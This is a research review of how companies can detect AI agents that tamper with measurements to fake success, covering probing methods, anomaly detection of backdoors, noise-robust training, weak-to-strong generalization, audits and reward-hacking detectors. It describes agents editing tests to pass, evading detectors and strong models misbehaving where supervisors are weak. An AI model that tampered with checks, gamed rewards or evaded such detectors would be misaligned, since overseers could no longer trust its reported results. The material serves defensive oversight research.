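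Other errors by supervisors have no half-finished version that would make the measurements conflict. For example, a reviewer with a mistaken belief about economics will approve bad advice even if nobody interferes with the measurements. Roger and colleagues therefore think tampering may be notably easier to detect than these errors, though they call this view "quite speculative". Some kinds of tampering might leave no trace even when they fail. Evidence of interference also cannot distinguish an AI that tampers with the measurements from one that defends them against somebody else's tampering.

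The advantage is limited to tasks whose measurements would be reliable if nobody tampered. Running a power plant is one such task, because its operators can measure in several ways whether it generates electricity. The advantage does not extend to research whose value becomes clear only when somebody has solved the whole problem. Some readers of the paper doubted that people could build reliable measurements for most of the important work they will want from AI.

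### How the methods work

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model, which I'll call the *predictor*, to predict each measurement and whether all of them would be positive. For each record, the predictor produces an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed about the record. A *probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results.

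Three simple approaches served as baselines:

- Train a fresh model on the trusted subset alone and hope that its idea of success carries over to harder cases.
- Train on all records and use the predictor itself as the judge. The theory gives this judge no reason to prefer real successes if it can predict every measurement exactly, but it may be less certain about the measurements when there has been tampering.
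- Leave the predictor unchanged and train a new probe on the trusted subset.

*Probing for evidence of tampering* uses the first hope. The probe learns to separate trusted records, which contain no tampering, from untrusted records whose measurements conflict. Each version of the vault data has 5,000 of these trusted records and 3,000 of the conflicting ones. The method leaves out all other untrusted records, including every fake success. The conflicting records correspond to the tampering the company caught, so the method tests whether a detector trained on caught cases can find the missed ones.

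*Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, which include both real and fake successes. The labels don't show which untrusted successes are fake. The hope is that fakes differ more from the trusted successes than hard but honest cases do, so the probe will be most confident in classifying the fakes as untrusted.

*Probing after concept erasure* removes information about the measurements from the embeddings and trains a probe on the trusted subset. The researchers subtract the average embedding of untrusted failures from the average embedding of untrusted successes, then erase the part of each embedding that lies along the resulting direction.

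A made-up embedding of two numbers shows why this could help. Let the first number be 1 if all measurements will be positive, and the second be 1 if the diamond is present. Real successes are then (1, 1), fakes (1, 0) and failures (0, 0). An ordinary probe trained on trusted records could rely on either number. If 20% of the apparent successes in the untrusted records are fakes, the average of those successes is (1, 0.8), which is the direction to erase. Erasing it leaves the second number minus 0.8 times the first, which is 0.2 for a real success, 0 for a failure and −0.8 for a fake. A probe that learns from trusted records to score 0.2 above 0 will give fakes the lowest score.

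*Exclusion fine-tuning* relies on the second hope. The researchers continue training the predictor's forecasts of individual measurements on all records, but they train its forecast that *all* measurements will be positive only on trusted records and untrusted failures. This excludes fake successes from the overall forecast's extra training, which therefore encourages the model to connect overall success with the diamond, as in the trusted records, and not with signs of tampering. The method fails if the model makes the overall forecast by combining its forecasts for the individual measurements, since those still respond to tampering.

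### Results by dataset

The researchers compared each method with a probe trained on the true labels, which shows roughly how well a method could do if it found the right information in the embedding.

| Dataset | Best method | Compared with a probe trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Probing for evidence of tampering | The paper's own accounts conflict |
| Stories | Probing for evidence of tampering | Far behind a nearly perfect probe |
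| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering | Well behind |
| Function correctness | The simple baselines | Far behind |

With a 350-million-parameter model, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the vault programs, dirtiness probing reached 0.91, and exclusion fine-tuning reached 0.89. Probing after concept erasure also beat the simple baselines.

Roger and colleagues describe the remaining gap on the vault data inconsistently. In discussing their results, they say that none of the methods comes close to the probe trained on true labels, but their summary table lists four methods as coming close. The best method has an AUROC of 0.93, and the maximum is 1, so the gap is at most 0.07, which is fair to call close in absolute terms. But if the probe trained on true labels scored 0.99, it would rank a fake above a real success in 1% of pairs, against 7% for the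 best method. On the stories too, their closing discussion is more favourable than their results.

A company would still have to choose a cut-off. The researchers did this without labels by treating the scores of all recorded successes as a mixture of two bell curves, the lower one for fakes. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two best methods let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

Filtering out fakes also removes real successes. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.93, a cut-off that admitted 5% of fakes would reject about a third of the real successes. In the running example, the company would keep about 4,000 real successes and 15 fakes, and its contamination rate would fall from 4.8% to about 0.4%. At an AUROC of 0.7, the same cut-off would reject more than 80% of the real successes. The lower curve would also be harder to find for the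 company than for the researchers, whose test data contained far more fakes.

In a further test on the vault data, the methods worked about as well on programs that used types of action left out of training. This suggests that they might catch some new tricks, although those actions came from the same hand-written collection as the ones used in training. In another test, the results barely changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. The model therefore seems to have relied little on what it had already learned about Python and mostly on patterns in the generated programs, which may not exist in real records.

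The other datasets support this caution. Conflicting measurements are strong evidence of interference in the vault programs and stories, but not in the text properties and function correctness datasets. A function with an innocent bug passes some tests and fails others, so a probe trained on conflicting test results learns about ordinary bugs. Measurements were also harder to predict on these two datasets, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.84, compared with at least 0.91 on the vault programs and stories. A model that can't predict the measurements probably hasn't learned much about what produces them. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their methods failed because of real weaknesses or because these datasets were poor imitations of tampering.

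### How the number of fake successes mattered

A company doesn't know its contamination rate, so it needs a method that works at many rates. Roger and colleagues varied the shares of real and fake successes in the vault data. Probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing stayed accurate across the range. Probing after concept erasure did better than both of these methods when fakes were common relative to real successes.

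These results make sense given how the methods work. Probing for evidence of tampering excludes all untrusted successes from the probe's training, so the number of fakes can affect the probe only through the underlying predictor. Concept erasure depends on the fakes directly. In the two-number example, a fake share of 20% leaves real successes at 0.2 and failures at 0, but a share of 1% leaves real successes at only 0.01, and noise in an actual embedding would easily hide that difference. Concept erasure may therefore work worst for a company with little tampering.

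Roger and colleagues report that a variation in which they added the untrusted successes to the probe's training data, as examples of records without tampering, did not work in practice. This is the most relevant result for the company. The approach is attractive because these are the kind of records the probe will have to assess, but it also labels every fake success as untampered.

The earlier theory predicts this. In the vault data, the added examples would include about 2,000 fully successful tampering cases, all labeled "clean", while the 3,000 partly successful cases are labeled "tampered". A probe that can tell the two groups apart should learn to accept the fully successful cases, just as the ideal judge accepted subtle tampering because reviewers seldom caught it. A company training a detector should therefore probably leave unverified successes out of the data rather than label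 them "clean".

Adding untrusted records whose measurements were *all negative* was less risky, because none of them could be a fake success. It made little difference on the vault programs and did not help on the stories.

### When trusted records point the wrong way

On the stories, probes trained on the trusted subset had an AUROC significantly below 0.5. They were worse than guessing at distinguishing real successes from fake ones, even though all their training labels were correct. According to Roger and colleagues, something that distinguishes real from fake successes must run opposite to what the probe naturally learns from trusted stories. More trusted stories of the same simple kind would probably not have fixed this.

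Roger also co-authored a later and broader test of training on easy cases, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to mathematics problems. They also tried methods that use no labels and look for the distinction that a model's internal state responds to most consistently.

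To make the task harder, the researchers added a conspicuous feature, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with the answer, to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. The most conspicuous features made the methods less accurate, even though these features were unrelated to correctness. In a dataset of political claims, most methods detected a claim's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the claim was factually correct. No method did reliably well on any of the paper's challenges, and combining easy labelled cases with label-free methods only partly helped.

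For a judge of outcome records, the conspicuous feature could be whether the measurements will look good. The predictor's training deliberately makes this feature prominent, and the feature always matches the truth on trusted records.

A variant of the stories shows that probing for evidence of tampering has a similar weakness. The researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's measurements would conflict and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe then failed, because it could learn "the auditor will find evidence" instead of "there is tampering", and the two differ exactly when tampering succeeds. Training an entire model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering, rather than a probe on top of the predictor, worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.9 to 0.95 in some versions. On the vault programs and text properties, though, training the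 whole predictor instead of a probe made the results worse. A company without true labels could not easily find out which method works better on its own records.

### Whether a detector must exist

All these methods assume that the difference between real and fake success is somewhere in the model's calculations. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers how this assumption could fail, using an old test for prime numbers as an analogy.

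To test whether a number *n* is prime, one picks a smaller number *a*, computes *a* to the power *n*, and divides the result by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. For *n* = 7 and *a* = 2, the power is 128 and the remainder is 2. For *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 is not prime. But 561 passes for every *a*, even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17. Exceptions like this are called Carmichael numbers.

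Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test for different reasons. A number *n* with no repeated prime factors passes for every *a* if *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. A prime always meets this condition because its only prime factor is itself. 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. The test gives the same result in both cases, and you can't tell from its steps which reason applied.

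In the analogy, a number that passes the test corresponds to a plan with good measurements. Primes correspond to plans that achieve the goal, and Carmichael numbers to plans that tamper. Carmichael numbers are rare, so the test is nearly always right about a number picked at random. But a search for a number that passes and also has some property few primes have may keep finding Carmichael numbers, much as an agent searching for plans with good measurements may find tampering when the real task is hard enough. A model that could predict measurements only through a test like this would not represent whether a plan involved tampering, so no probe or interpretability method could extract the answer from it.

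The analogy is imperfect because better tests do distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers. ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms without a known efficient test to tell them apart. But mathematicians used the old test for a long time before they found better ones in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive the better tests automatically from the old one. ARC put the chance at perhaps 20% that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

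That estimate concerns a guarantee for every possible case, which is a much higher standard than a company needs. The experiments provide little evidence for or against the estimate, because Roger and colleagues deliberately looked for datasets in which a model trained on true labels could identify the fakes. The clearest examples were the vault programs and the stories. On those two, the model could have learned to identify the fakes, but the methods fell short because they lacked the right labels. With real records, we can't assume that a model could identify the fakes even if it were trained on true labels.

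If some tampering is indistinguishable from success, ARC's main alternative is to make the measurements so robust that tampering is harder than the task. A less demanding option is to make tampering too difficult to happen by accident, then look for signs that an agent is attempting it. ARC is uneasy about relying on robust measurements because the most capable systems would still gain from tampering, and only the defences would stop them.

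### Training an agent against the detector

Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, so no agent had a reason to evade their detectors. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later experiments train agents that gain by avoiding detection.

Some readers thought the problem was more fundamental and that a fixed detector could not be enough. An agent that is penalized whenever a detector flags tampering will look for behaviour that has the same benefits but that the detector misses. Developers would therefore have to keep revising what counts as bad behaviour during training, and in doing so they would lose the special structure that was supposed to make tampering easier to detect.

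The researchers replied that people would do the revising. Human raters would read a report on everything the agent did and its effects on, say, a program or a bank account, and their ratings would supply the reward. The detector would only have to protect the report and the raters from interference. The researchers hope that such interference looks so different inside the model that a fixed detector will be enough. The critics answered that there is usually no sharp line between wanted and unwanted behaviour, and that training gives an agent an incentive not to develop one. Both sides accepted that the danger is smaller where people can oversee the work effectively, but neither had experiments to settle the disagreement.

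Training would also leave fewer records in which the measurements conflict, because an agent that loses reward for conflicts will learn to produce fewer of them. The best of the methods needs those records as examples. Roger and colleagues propose that people write examples of partial tampering, which may be possible even if they could not fool all the measurements at once. Another option is to train a copy of the agent to tamper in a safe environment. Both would help only if the artificial tampering resembled the agent's own.

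### Later work on unusual mechanisms

Few later studies have used these four datasets. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, which is about models that learn a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar data. Most related research uses other data and concerns *mechanistic anomaly detection*, the general problem of noticing when a model has reached its output in an unusual way.

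EleutherAI, a research group, trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". Bob's answers were often right, so a detector could not identify them just by looking for errors. A simple method that had no examples labelled as Bob's distinguished the two kinds of answer with an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned the difference thoroughly.

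The result depended heavily on the model. When EleutherAI repeated the work with Llama 3.1 8B instead of Mistral 7B, detection was much worse on tasks other than arithmetic, even though the new model had learned the tasks better on average. This was probably because its internal states for Alice and Bob were closer together. A method that works on a company's current judge may therefore fail on the judge that replaces it, and people could not tell this from the new judge's accuracy.

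*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports the most promising recent results. Most earlier methods look for unusual embeddings, but an adversary can sometimes produce harmful behaviour with normal-looking embeddings. Keenan and colleagues instead make many small changes to a model's weights and record how its errors on different examples rise and fall. If the errors on a new example rise and fall with those on trusted examples, the model probably handles them in the same way. Otherwise, the method flags the new example.

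They tested this mainly on *backdoors*, hidden triggers planted to make a model misbehave. The method achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor in language models, including models trained to hide the trigger's effect on their embeddings. It needs only a small trusted set and not the original training data, which would suit a company with few verified records.

In typical backdoor tests, trusted examples resemble the ordinary inputs that the model will receive, so almost anything unusual is suspect. With tampering, a company's trusted records may cover only easy tasks, so an honest success on a hard task can look unusual too. A detector that flagged all such work would reject many of the successes that the company most wants its judge to recognise. This is a practical concern because Keenan and colleagues found early evidence that the method also flags unfamiliar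 but harmless images. Their backdoor results do not show how it would rank a real success on a hard task against a fake one.

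## Experiments with noise-robust training and trusted labels

Researchers have developed many general remedies for wrong labels, and a company could use them without knowing anything about tampering. Several of the best known date from 2018, when researchers tested them mostly on small photographs whose labels they had corrupted themselves. More recent work applies the same ideas to reward models. Some remedies need a subset of trusted labels, while others rely on wrong labels usually being harder for a model to fit than right ones.

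### Estimating error rates from a trusted sample

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, use trusted examples to estimate how often each class gets each wrong label. They first train a model to predict the untrusted labels, errors included. They then average its predictions on the trusted examples of each class to get that class's error rates. Finally, they train a new model, applying the error rates to its predictions before comparing them with the untrusted labels. The new model can then predict the true class without being penalized for disagreeing with wrong labels.

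The estimate is valid if knowing an example's true class would not help predict its recorded label once the example itself is known. The correction also applies the same error rates to every example in a class.

When errors depend only on the class, the method works well. In one test, all the mislabeled images in a class were given the same wrong label. Across label error rates from 0% to 100%, the corrected model misclassified an average of 6.6% of new images, compared with 53.3% for a model trained without correction and 39.6% for one trained only on the trusted 5% of the data.

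The gains were smaller when the wrong labels came from a poorly trained classifier, whose mistakes depended on the image. The correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% of the data trusted, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10% trusted.

If the company from the running example verified 1,000 of its 10,000 records at random, the sample would include about 400 failures, 40 of them tampered. A model that matched the frequencies of the recorded labels exactly would give the tampered failures a 75% chance of a success label and the honest failures a 0% chance, so the estimated error rate for failures would be 30/400, or 7.5%. This estimate is correct, but applying it to every failure is the same as the class-based correction described earlier, which cannot reorder a judge's scores and lowers the score for tampering only to 0.73.

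Hendrycks and colleagues also train the new model directly on the trusted examples, which helps more here because 40 tampered tasks now have reliable failure labels. An ideal judge that sees both the tampering and whether the work appears to have succeeded would lower its score for tampering to 0.65. Honest work would still average 0.625, so an agent would gain slightly by tampering. Counting each trusted record five times would lower the score for tampering to 0.44. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the trusted examples of tampering, and little from the estimated error rate.

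### Weighting records by their effect on trusted ones

In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) use trusted examples to set the weight of each untrusted example. At every training step, their program calculates whether learning slightly more from an example would reduce the model's errors on the trusted set. If so, the example gets a positive weight, and otherwise it gets zero.

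An untrusted example's weight depends on how closely it resembles the trusted examples inside the model and whether both would push the model's predictions in the same direction. A fake success loses its weight if the trusted set contains similar tampering labelled as failure. If the trusted set contains only easy, untampered tasks, the fake success may resemble the trusted successes and gain weight. A detected case of tampering that looks similar but is labelled as failure would conflict with those successes and could lose its weight, so the method could discard the company's correct labels and keep its wrong ones.

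Ren and colleagues argue that without an unbiased reference set, the problem is "inherently ill-defined", because two sensible rules contradict each other. Someone worried about wrong labels should distrust examples that the model fits badly, while someone worried about rare classes should give them more attention.

With 40% of labels randomly changed and 1,000 trusted images, their method classified 86.9% of new images correctly, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training. Random weights reached 86.1%, so most of that gain did not depend on finding the wrong labels. The method had a larger advantage over random weights when all the wrong labels were the same "background" class. It reached 86.7% with only ten trusted images per class, while random weights reached 69.5%.

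When Hendrycks and colleagues tried the method on a harder set of images with 100 classes, it did worse than no correction, with an average error of 70.0% compared with 54.4%. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a successor by Shu and colleagues that learns a rule for turning an example's penalty into a weight. If the weight depends on the penalty alone, the rule must treat a fake success that the judge fits well like any other well-fitted record.

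### Dropping records that are hard to fit

When no trusted labels are available, a common approach is to treat examples with small penalties as correctly labeled. *Co-teaching*, from 2018, trains two models together. In each batch, both models pick the examples on which their own penalties are smallest, and each then learns from the other's picks, so that neither simply reinforces its own mistakes.

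This works for random errors because a wrong label then contradicts the labels of similar examples. With tampering, most similar records have the same wrong label. The ideal judge in the running example scores tampering at 0.75, so the penalty is −log 0.75, or 0.29, for a fake success and −log 0.25, or 1.39, for a caught case. All other records have a penalty of zero. If the company removed the 1% of records with the largest penalties, it would remove exactly the 100 caught cases, which are all correctly labelled. A judge trained on the rest would score tampering at 1.

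If the judge can distinguish crude tampering from subtle tampering, the filter works better, but only on crude tampering. The four caught subtle cases and the 24 crude fakes then have the largest penalties. Removing these 28 records would lower the score for crude tampering from 0.20 to 0 and raise the score for subtle tampering from 0.986 to 1. The filter would keep all 276 subtle fakes, which have penalties of about 0.01.

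A filter would drop rare honest successes before fake ones. Suppose honest attempts at some unusual kind of task succeed 10% of the time, and the judge cannot distinguish these successes from failures using the record. It scores every attempt at 0.1, so each real success has a penalty of 2.3, eight times that of a fake success scored at 0.75. With the real successes removed, the retrained judge would learn that attempts at such tasks always fail.

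*Confident learning*, another popular method, flags a label only when a model is confident that the label is wrong. It averages the model's probability of success over all recorded successes, then flags any recorded failure whose probability of success is above that average. It checks recorded successes the same way, using the probability of failure. In the running example, these averages are about 0.99 and 0.98. The judge gives tampered tasks a 0.75 chance of success and a 0.25 chance of failure, so the method flags nothing, and the company might conclude that its labels are clean.

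*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied a confident-learning tool to five datasets used to train reward models. The tool flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels. A flag shows only that a model disagreed with a label, so these figures are not measured error rates. A rate near one half may just mean the model could not predict people's preferences. The paper's own method, SelectiveRM, leaves out a chosen share of the records, those whose labels disagree most with the judge's predictions for similar records. Records of caught tampering are again at risk of being left out, because similar records with success labels outnumber them.

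### Stopping before the judge memorises errors

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so stopping training early can keep a model from memorising random errors. In Ren and colleagues' test with the background class, early stopping raised accuracy from 59.5% to 65.0% for ordinary training and from 68.9% to 79.2% for one correction method.

But tampering can also follow a general pattern that a judge can learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) compared different kinds of wrong label at the same overall error rate. Models trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on labels with a smaller model's errors often improved at first and then began to copy the errors. When all the errors were on the longest examples, which made the errors easy to predict, the models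 copied them much sooner. If a judge learns to accept tampering as quickly as it learns to recognise good work, stopping training early cannot separate the two.

Developers also need a way to decide when to stop training. On a group of language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the true labels raised the researchers' measure of success by about 15 percentage points, but stopping according to the faulty labels raised it by only about 5. A trusted set that contains no examples of tampering would not help the company decide either.

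### Recent tests on reward models

Noise-robust training methods are still usually tested on random label errors, and a method can pass such a test yet fail on tampering. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reversing a random share of preference labels as a standard protocol. Even ordinary reward models cope fairly well with random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a model's benchmark accuracy only from 84.3% to 75.7%.

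Noise-robust training can also reduce performance when the labels are good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which concerns training a language model directly on preferences, reports that the ordinary method outperformed the robust ones when the labels had no noise.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding comparison in *CleanRM*, a later paper by some of the SelectiveRM researchers. They used three datasets of rated chatbot responses, kept 5% of the labels correct as a trusted sample, and reversed some of the others. Each response's chance of having its label reversed depended on another reward model's scores. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model explained. A perfect model scores 1, and a negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average every time.

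| Training method | Trusted labels? | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Co-teaching | No | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Correction by Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Weighting rule by Shu and colleagues | Yes | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| CleanRM with a single error rate | Yes | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
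| CleanRM | Yes | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The older methods were only modestly better than ordinary training, and having trusted labels mattered less than how a method used them. SelectiveRM, which uses no trusted labels, beat both older methods that use them. CleanRM did best, but it lost much of its advantage when the researchers made it use a single error rate for all responses.

CleanRM estimates the two error rates in Menon and colleagues' formula, *a* for real successes and *b* for failures, separately for each record. It then converts each label, 1 for success or 0 for failure, into an estimate of the true outcome:

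(label − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

The program adjusts the error rates until the untrusted records, with their estimated labels, match the trusted records as closely as possible. It compares both the contents and the labels of the records, so a trusted record mainly affects the rates for similar records. A second model is then trained with a penalty corrected using those rates.

The company needs this kind of correction. For tampered tasks, the right values are *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.75. Each fake success keeps a value of 1 and each caught case gets −3, so the 400 tasks correctly average zero. The calculation depends on the caught cases to offset the fakes. If reviewers had caught none, *b* would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero.

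CleanRM's guarantee also requires that the records similar to any given record include both trusted successes and trusted failures. Tampered tasks break this condition because the agent failed at all of them. The method might still find *b*, the one rate that matters, if the trusted sample included enough tampered tasks. A random 5% of the company's records would contain about 20, 14 of them subtle. In the experiment, the error rates varied with a general quality score, so the results do not show whether CleanRM could learn the error rate of one rare trick from so few examples.

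The better reward models improved the agents trained on them. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against each reward model and tested it with requests designed to provoke harmful answers. On one set of requests, 66.5% of answers were safe with the ordinary reward model and 79.4% with CleanRM.

### A few good labels or many poor ones

A company with a limited budget has to choose between checking a few records thoroughly and collecting many with unreliable labels. Hendrycks and colleagues' test with the poorly trained classifier compares the two options directly. The training set had 50,000 images, and only 40% of the classifier's labels were correct. The table shows the percentage of new images that each model misclassified.

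| Number of trusted labels | Trusted labels only | All labels, uncorrected | All labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62.9 | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| 2,500 | 39.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 |
| 5,000 | 31.3 | 25.9 | 19.2 |

A model trained on 500 trusted labels and 49,500 poor ones did better than a model trained on 5,000 trusted labels alone. Most of the poor labels were wrong, but the errors were spread over nine other classes, so the right answer could still be the most common label for similar images.

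When errors are more consistent, training on only the trusted labels can instead work better than training on all the labels without correction. In the test where each class had a single wrong label, training on 5,000 trusted labels gave an average error of 31.3%, compared with 53.2% for all the labels uncorrected. The 53.2% is an average over label error rates up to 100%, so it includes cases in which nearly every untrusted label was wrong.

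The running example contains both situations. The company's labels for honest work are all correct, so thousands of them are more useful than a few hundred verified ones. For tampering, more records collected in the same way would only reinforce the wrong answer. It therefore makes sense to learn about ordinary work from the large dataset and spend the checking budget on the kinds of records whose labels may be consistently wrong.

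Adding to a trusted set can stop improving results quite quickly. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 trusted images, and using only 15 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. On UltraFeedback, CleanRM's results levelled off at about 60% of its trusted sample. Errors were common in these tests, whereas 100 random records from the company would include only four tampered tasks.

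### Whether a strong judge outgrows its teacher's errors

A capable judge might be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. A large language model has already learned much about programs and tests before it is trained as a judge, so it may be able to learn which question to answer even from faulty labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea by training large models on labels from small ones.

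Researchers trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to measure its performance ceiling. *Performance gap recovered* is the share of the gap between the small model's performance and that ceiling that the large model closes when trained on the small model's faulty labels. If the small model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model reaches 75% with the faulty labels, it has recovered half the gap.

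On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a roughly GPT-2-level model. Reward models, which are closer to the judges considered here, usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

The researchers improved the results on language tasks by rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The same reward would help an AI judge detect tampering only if the judge already leaned toward the right answer. If it confidently mistook tampering for success, the reward would make it more confident in that mistake.

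The large models copied some of their supervisors' errors, although larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may look too good, because future models may be much better at predicting what people will say. In one test, they made the errors easier to copy by adding a sentence to each question that gave the small model's opinion, such as "I think this is correct." The large models then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, and 4.6% with the confidence reward, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks.

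A record that contains the test results is much like a question with the supervisor's opinion attached, because the judge can predict the recorded result by reading that the tests passed, without determining whether the program works. Hiding the test results from the judge might make this shortcut harder, but a capable judge could still infer from the code which tests would pass.

Strong models may also do worse where their supervisors know least. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied models trained toward goals that can conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. In every setting they tried, some strong models behaved well in areas their weak supervisor understood and badly in areas it did not. The problem grew as the gap in ability between the two models widened. First training a model of intermediate strength helped only to a limited extent. The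 researchers call this behavior "deception", but the pattern of errors alone does not show that a model intends to deceive.

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured a related pattern in pairs of chatbot responses. They calculated what share of the strong model's errors were *blind-spot* errors, in which the strong model was confidently wrong while the weak model was unsure. Across two datasets and four combinations of training methods, the share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%. In all four comparisons, it was higher when the strong model learned by reinforcement learning than when it learned by imitating responses the weak model preferred.

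The best warning sign was a wide spread in the strong model's confidence scores. The link is partly built into the measure, since a model whose scores all stay near 50% cannot be confidently wrong. Osooli and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because it rests on eight settings and one family of models. Their measure also leaves out cases in which both models are confidently wrong. Subtle tampering would often produce such cases, because reviewers who miss it may record a success without doubting it.

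### Auditing 100 recorded successes

The trusted labels in these experiments were correct because the researchers already had the answers. A company would have to get trusted labels from auditors. If it picked 100 of its 6,300 recorded successes at random, 4.8 would be fake on average, and there would be a 99% chance of including at least one fake. If the auditors made no mistakes, finding five fakes would suggest that between about 2% and 11% of the recorded successes were fake.

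Correcting five labels would barely change the training data, lowering the contamination rate only from 4.8% to 4.7%. The audit would be more useful for revealing a pattern. If all five fakes involved edited tests, the company could then check other successes with edited tests.

All this assumes that the auditors recognise the fakes. About 4.4 of the 4.8 fakes would be subtle. If the auditors were no better than the original reviewers, who caught 80% of crude tampering and 1.4% of subtle tampering, they would recognise 0.4 fakes on average, and about 70% of such audits would find none. The fakes they missed would enter the trusted subset as verified successes, and every method that relies on the subset would treat them as correct.

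An audit aimed at suspicious records would find more fakes, but what it found would depend on how the company chose the records. The company could start with records that resemble caught tampering. An ideal detector trained on the caught cases would pick out the 24 crude fakes, and the company could choose the other 76 records at random. Alternatively, it could choose among successes with edited tests. Suppose, more realistically, that 600 real successes also involved legitimate changes to the tests, so that one third of the 900 successes with edited tests are fake.

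| Records audited | Fakes in the sample | Recognised by auditors no better than the reviewers | Fakes verified as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random successes | 4.8 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 24 that resemble caught tampering, 76 random | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 100 with edited tests | 33 | 2.6 | 31 |
| 100 easy tasks without tampering | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Auditing successes in which the tests were edited is the best choice if the auditors are excellent, because it finds seven times as many fakes as a random audit and most of them are subtle. It is the worst choice for ordinary auditors, because it adds 31 fakes to the trusted subset. A company should therefore test its auditors on tampering it has planted before relying on their verdicts. Ordinary auditors can more easily judge records that resemble caught tampering, but nearly all the fakes they would recognise there are of the crude kind the company already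 knows about.

Easy tasks are safe to verify but provide no information about tampering. If the company used them to estimate error rates with Hendrycks and colleagues' method, it would find no failures labelled as successes, so it would make no correction.

A company can also split its audits between successes with edited tests and successes without them. Suppose excellent auditors checked 50 random records from each group. They would find about 17 fakes in the first group, which implies about 300 among all 900 successes with edited tests. The standard error would be about 60, compared with about 130 for a fully random audit of 100 records. The auditors would find none in the second group, but its 5,400 records could still include up to about 310 fakes of a kind that nobody had thought to look for.

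## Experiments with detectors trained on known cases of tampering

Once a company has caught some tampering, it can train a detector on those cases and run it over the rest of its records. How much this helps depends on whether the detector can recognise kinds of tampering missing from its training data. To test this, several groups in 2026 trained detectors on some cases of reward hacking and ran them on others. In this section, AUROC measures how well a detector separates cases of hacking from honest records.

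### How well untrained models detect hacking

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven public datasets with 92,761 rows in total. Their main tests used 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets, about half of which showed hacking:

- School of Reward Hacks has short tasks whose instructions give away a flawed scoring rule, such as rating a recommendation letter partly by its number of positive words.
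- Jozdien's dataset has hacked answers to coding and literary questions.
- The Matonski prompts show the model grading code that reads the right answers from a file.
- Countdown-Code is the number puzzle from the earlier experiment on contaminated traces.
- MALT and TRACE have agents that use software tools over many steps.

The researchers asked six general-purpose language models how likely it was that each transcript showed hacking. The models got no labelled examples, but their instructions listed common kinds of hacking, including tampering with tests. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 and was right 93% of the time.

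Results were worse on MALT and TRACE, the datasets that most resemble an agent's outcome records. The four strongest models with results for all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the others, and the share of hacks they found was 25 to 28 points lower. MALT and TRACE also differ from the other datasets in transcript length, the kinds of hacking, and how people checked the labels, so tool use may not be the cause of the worse results.

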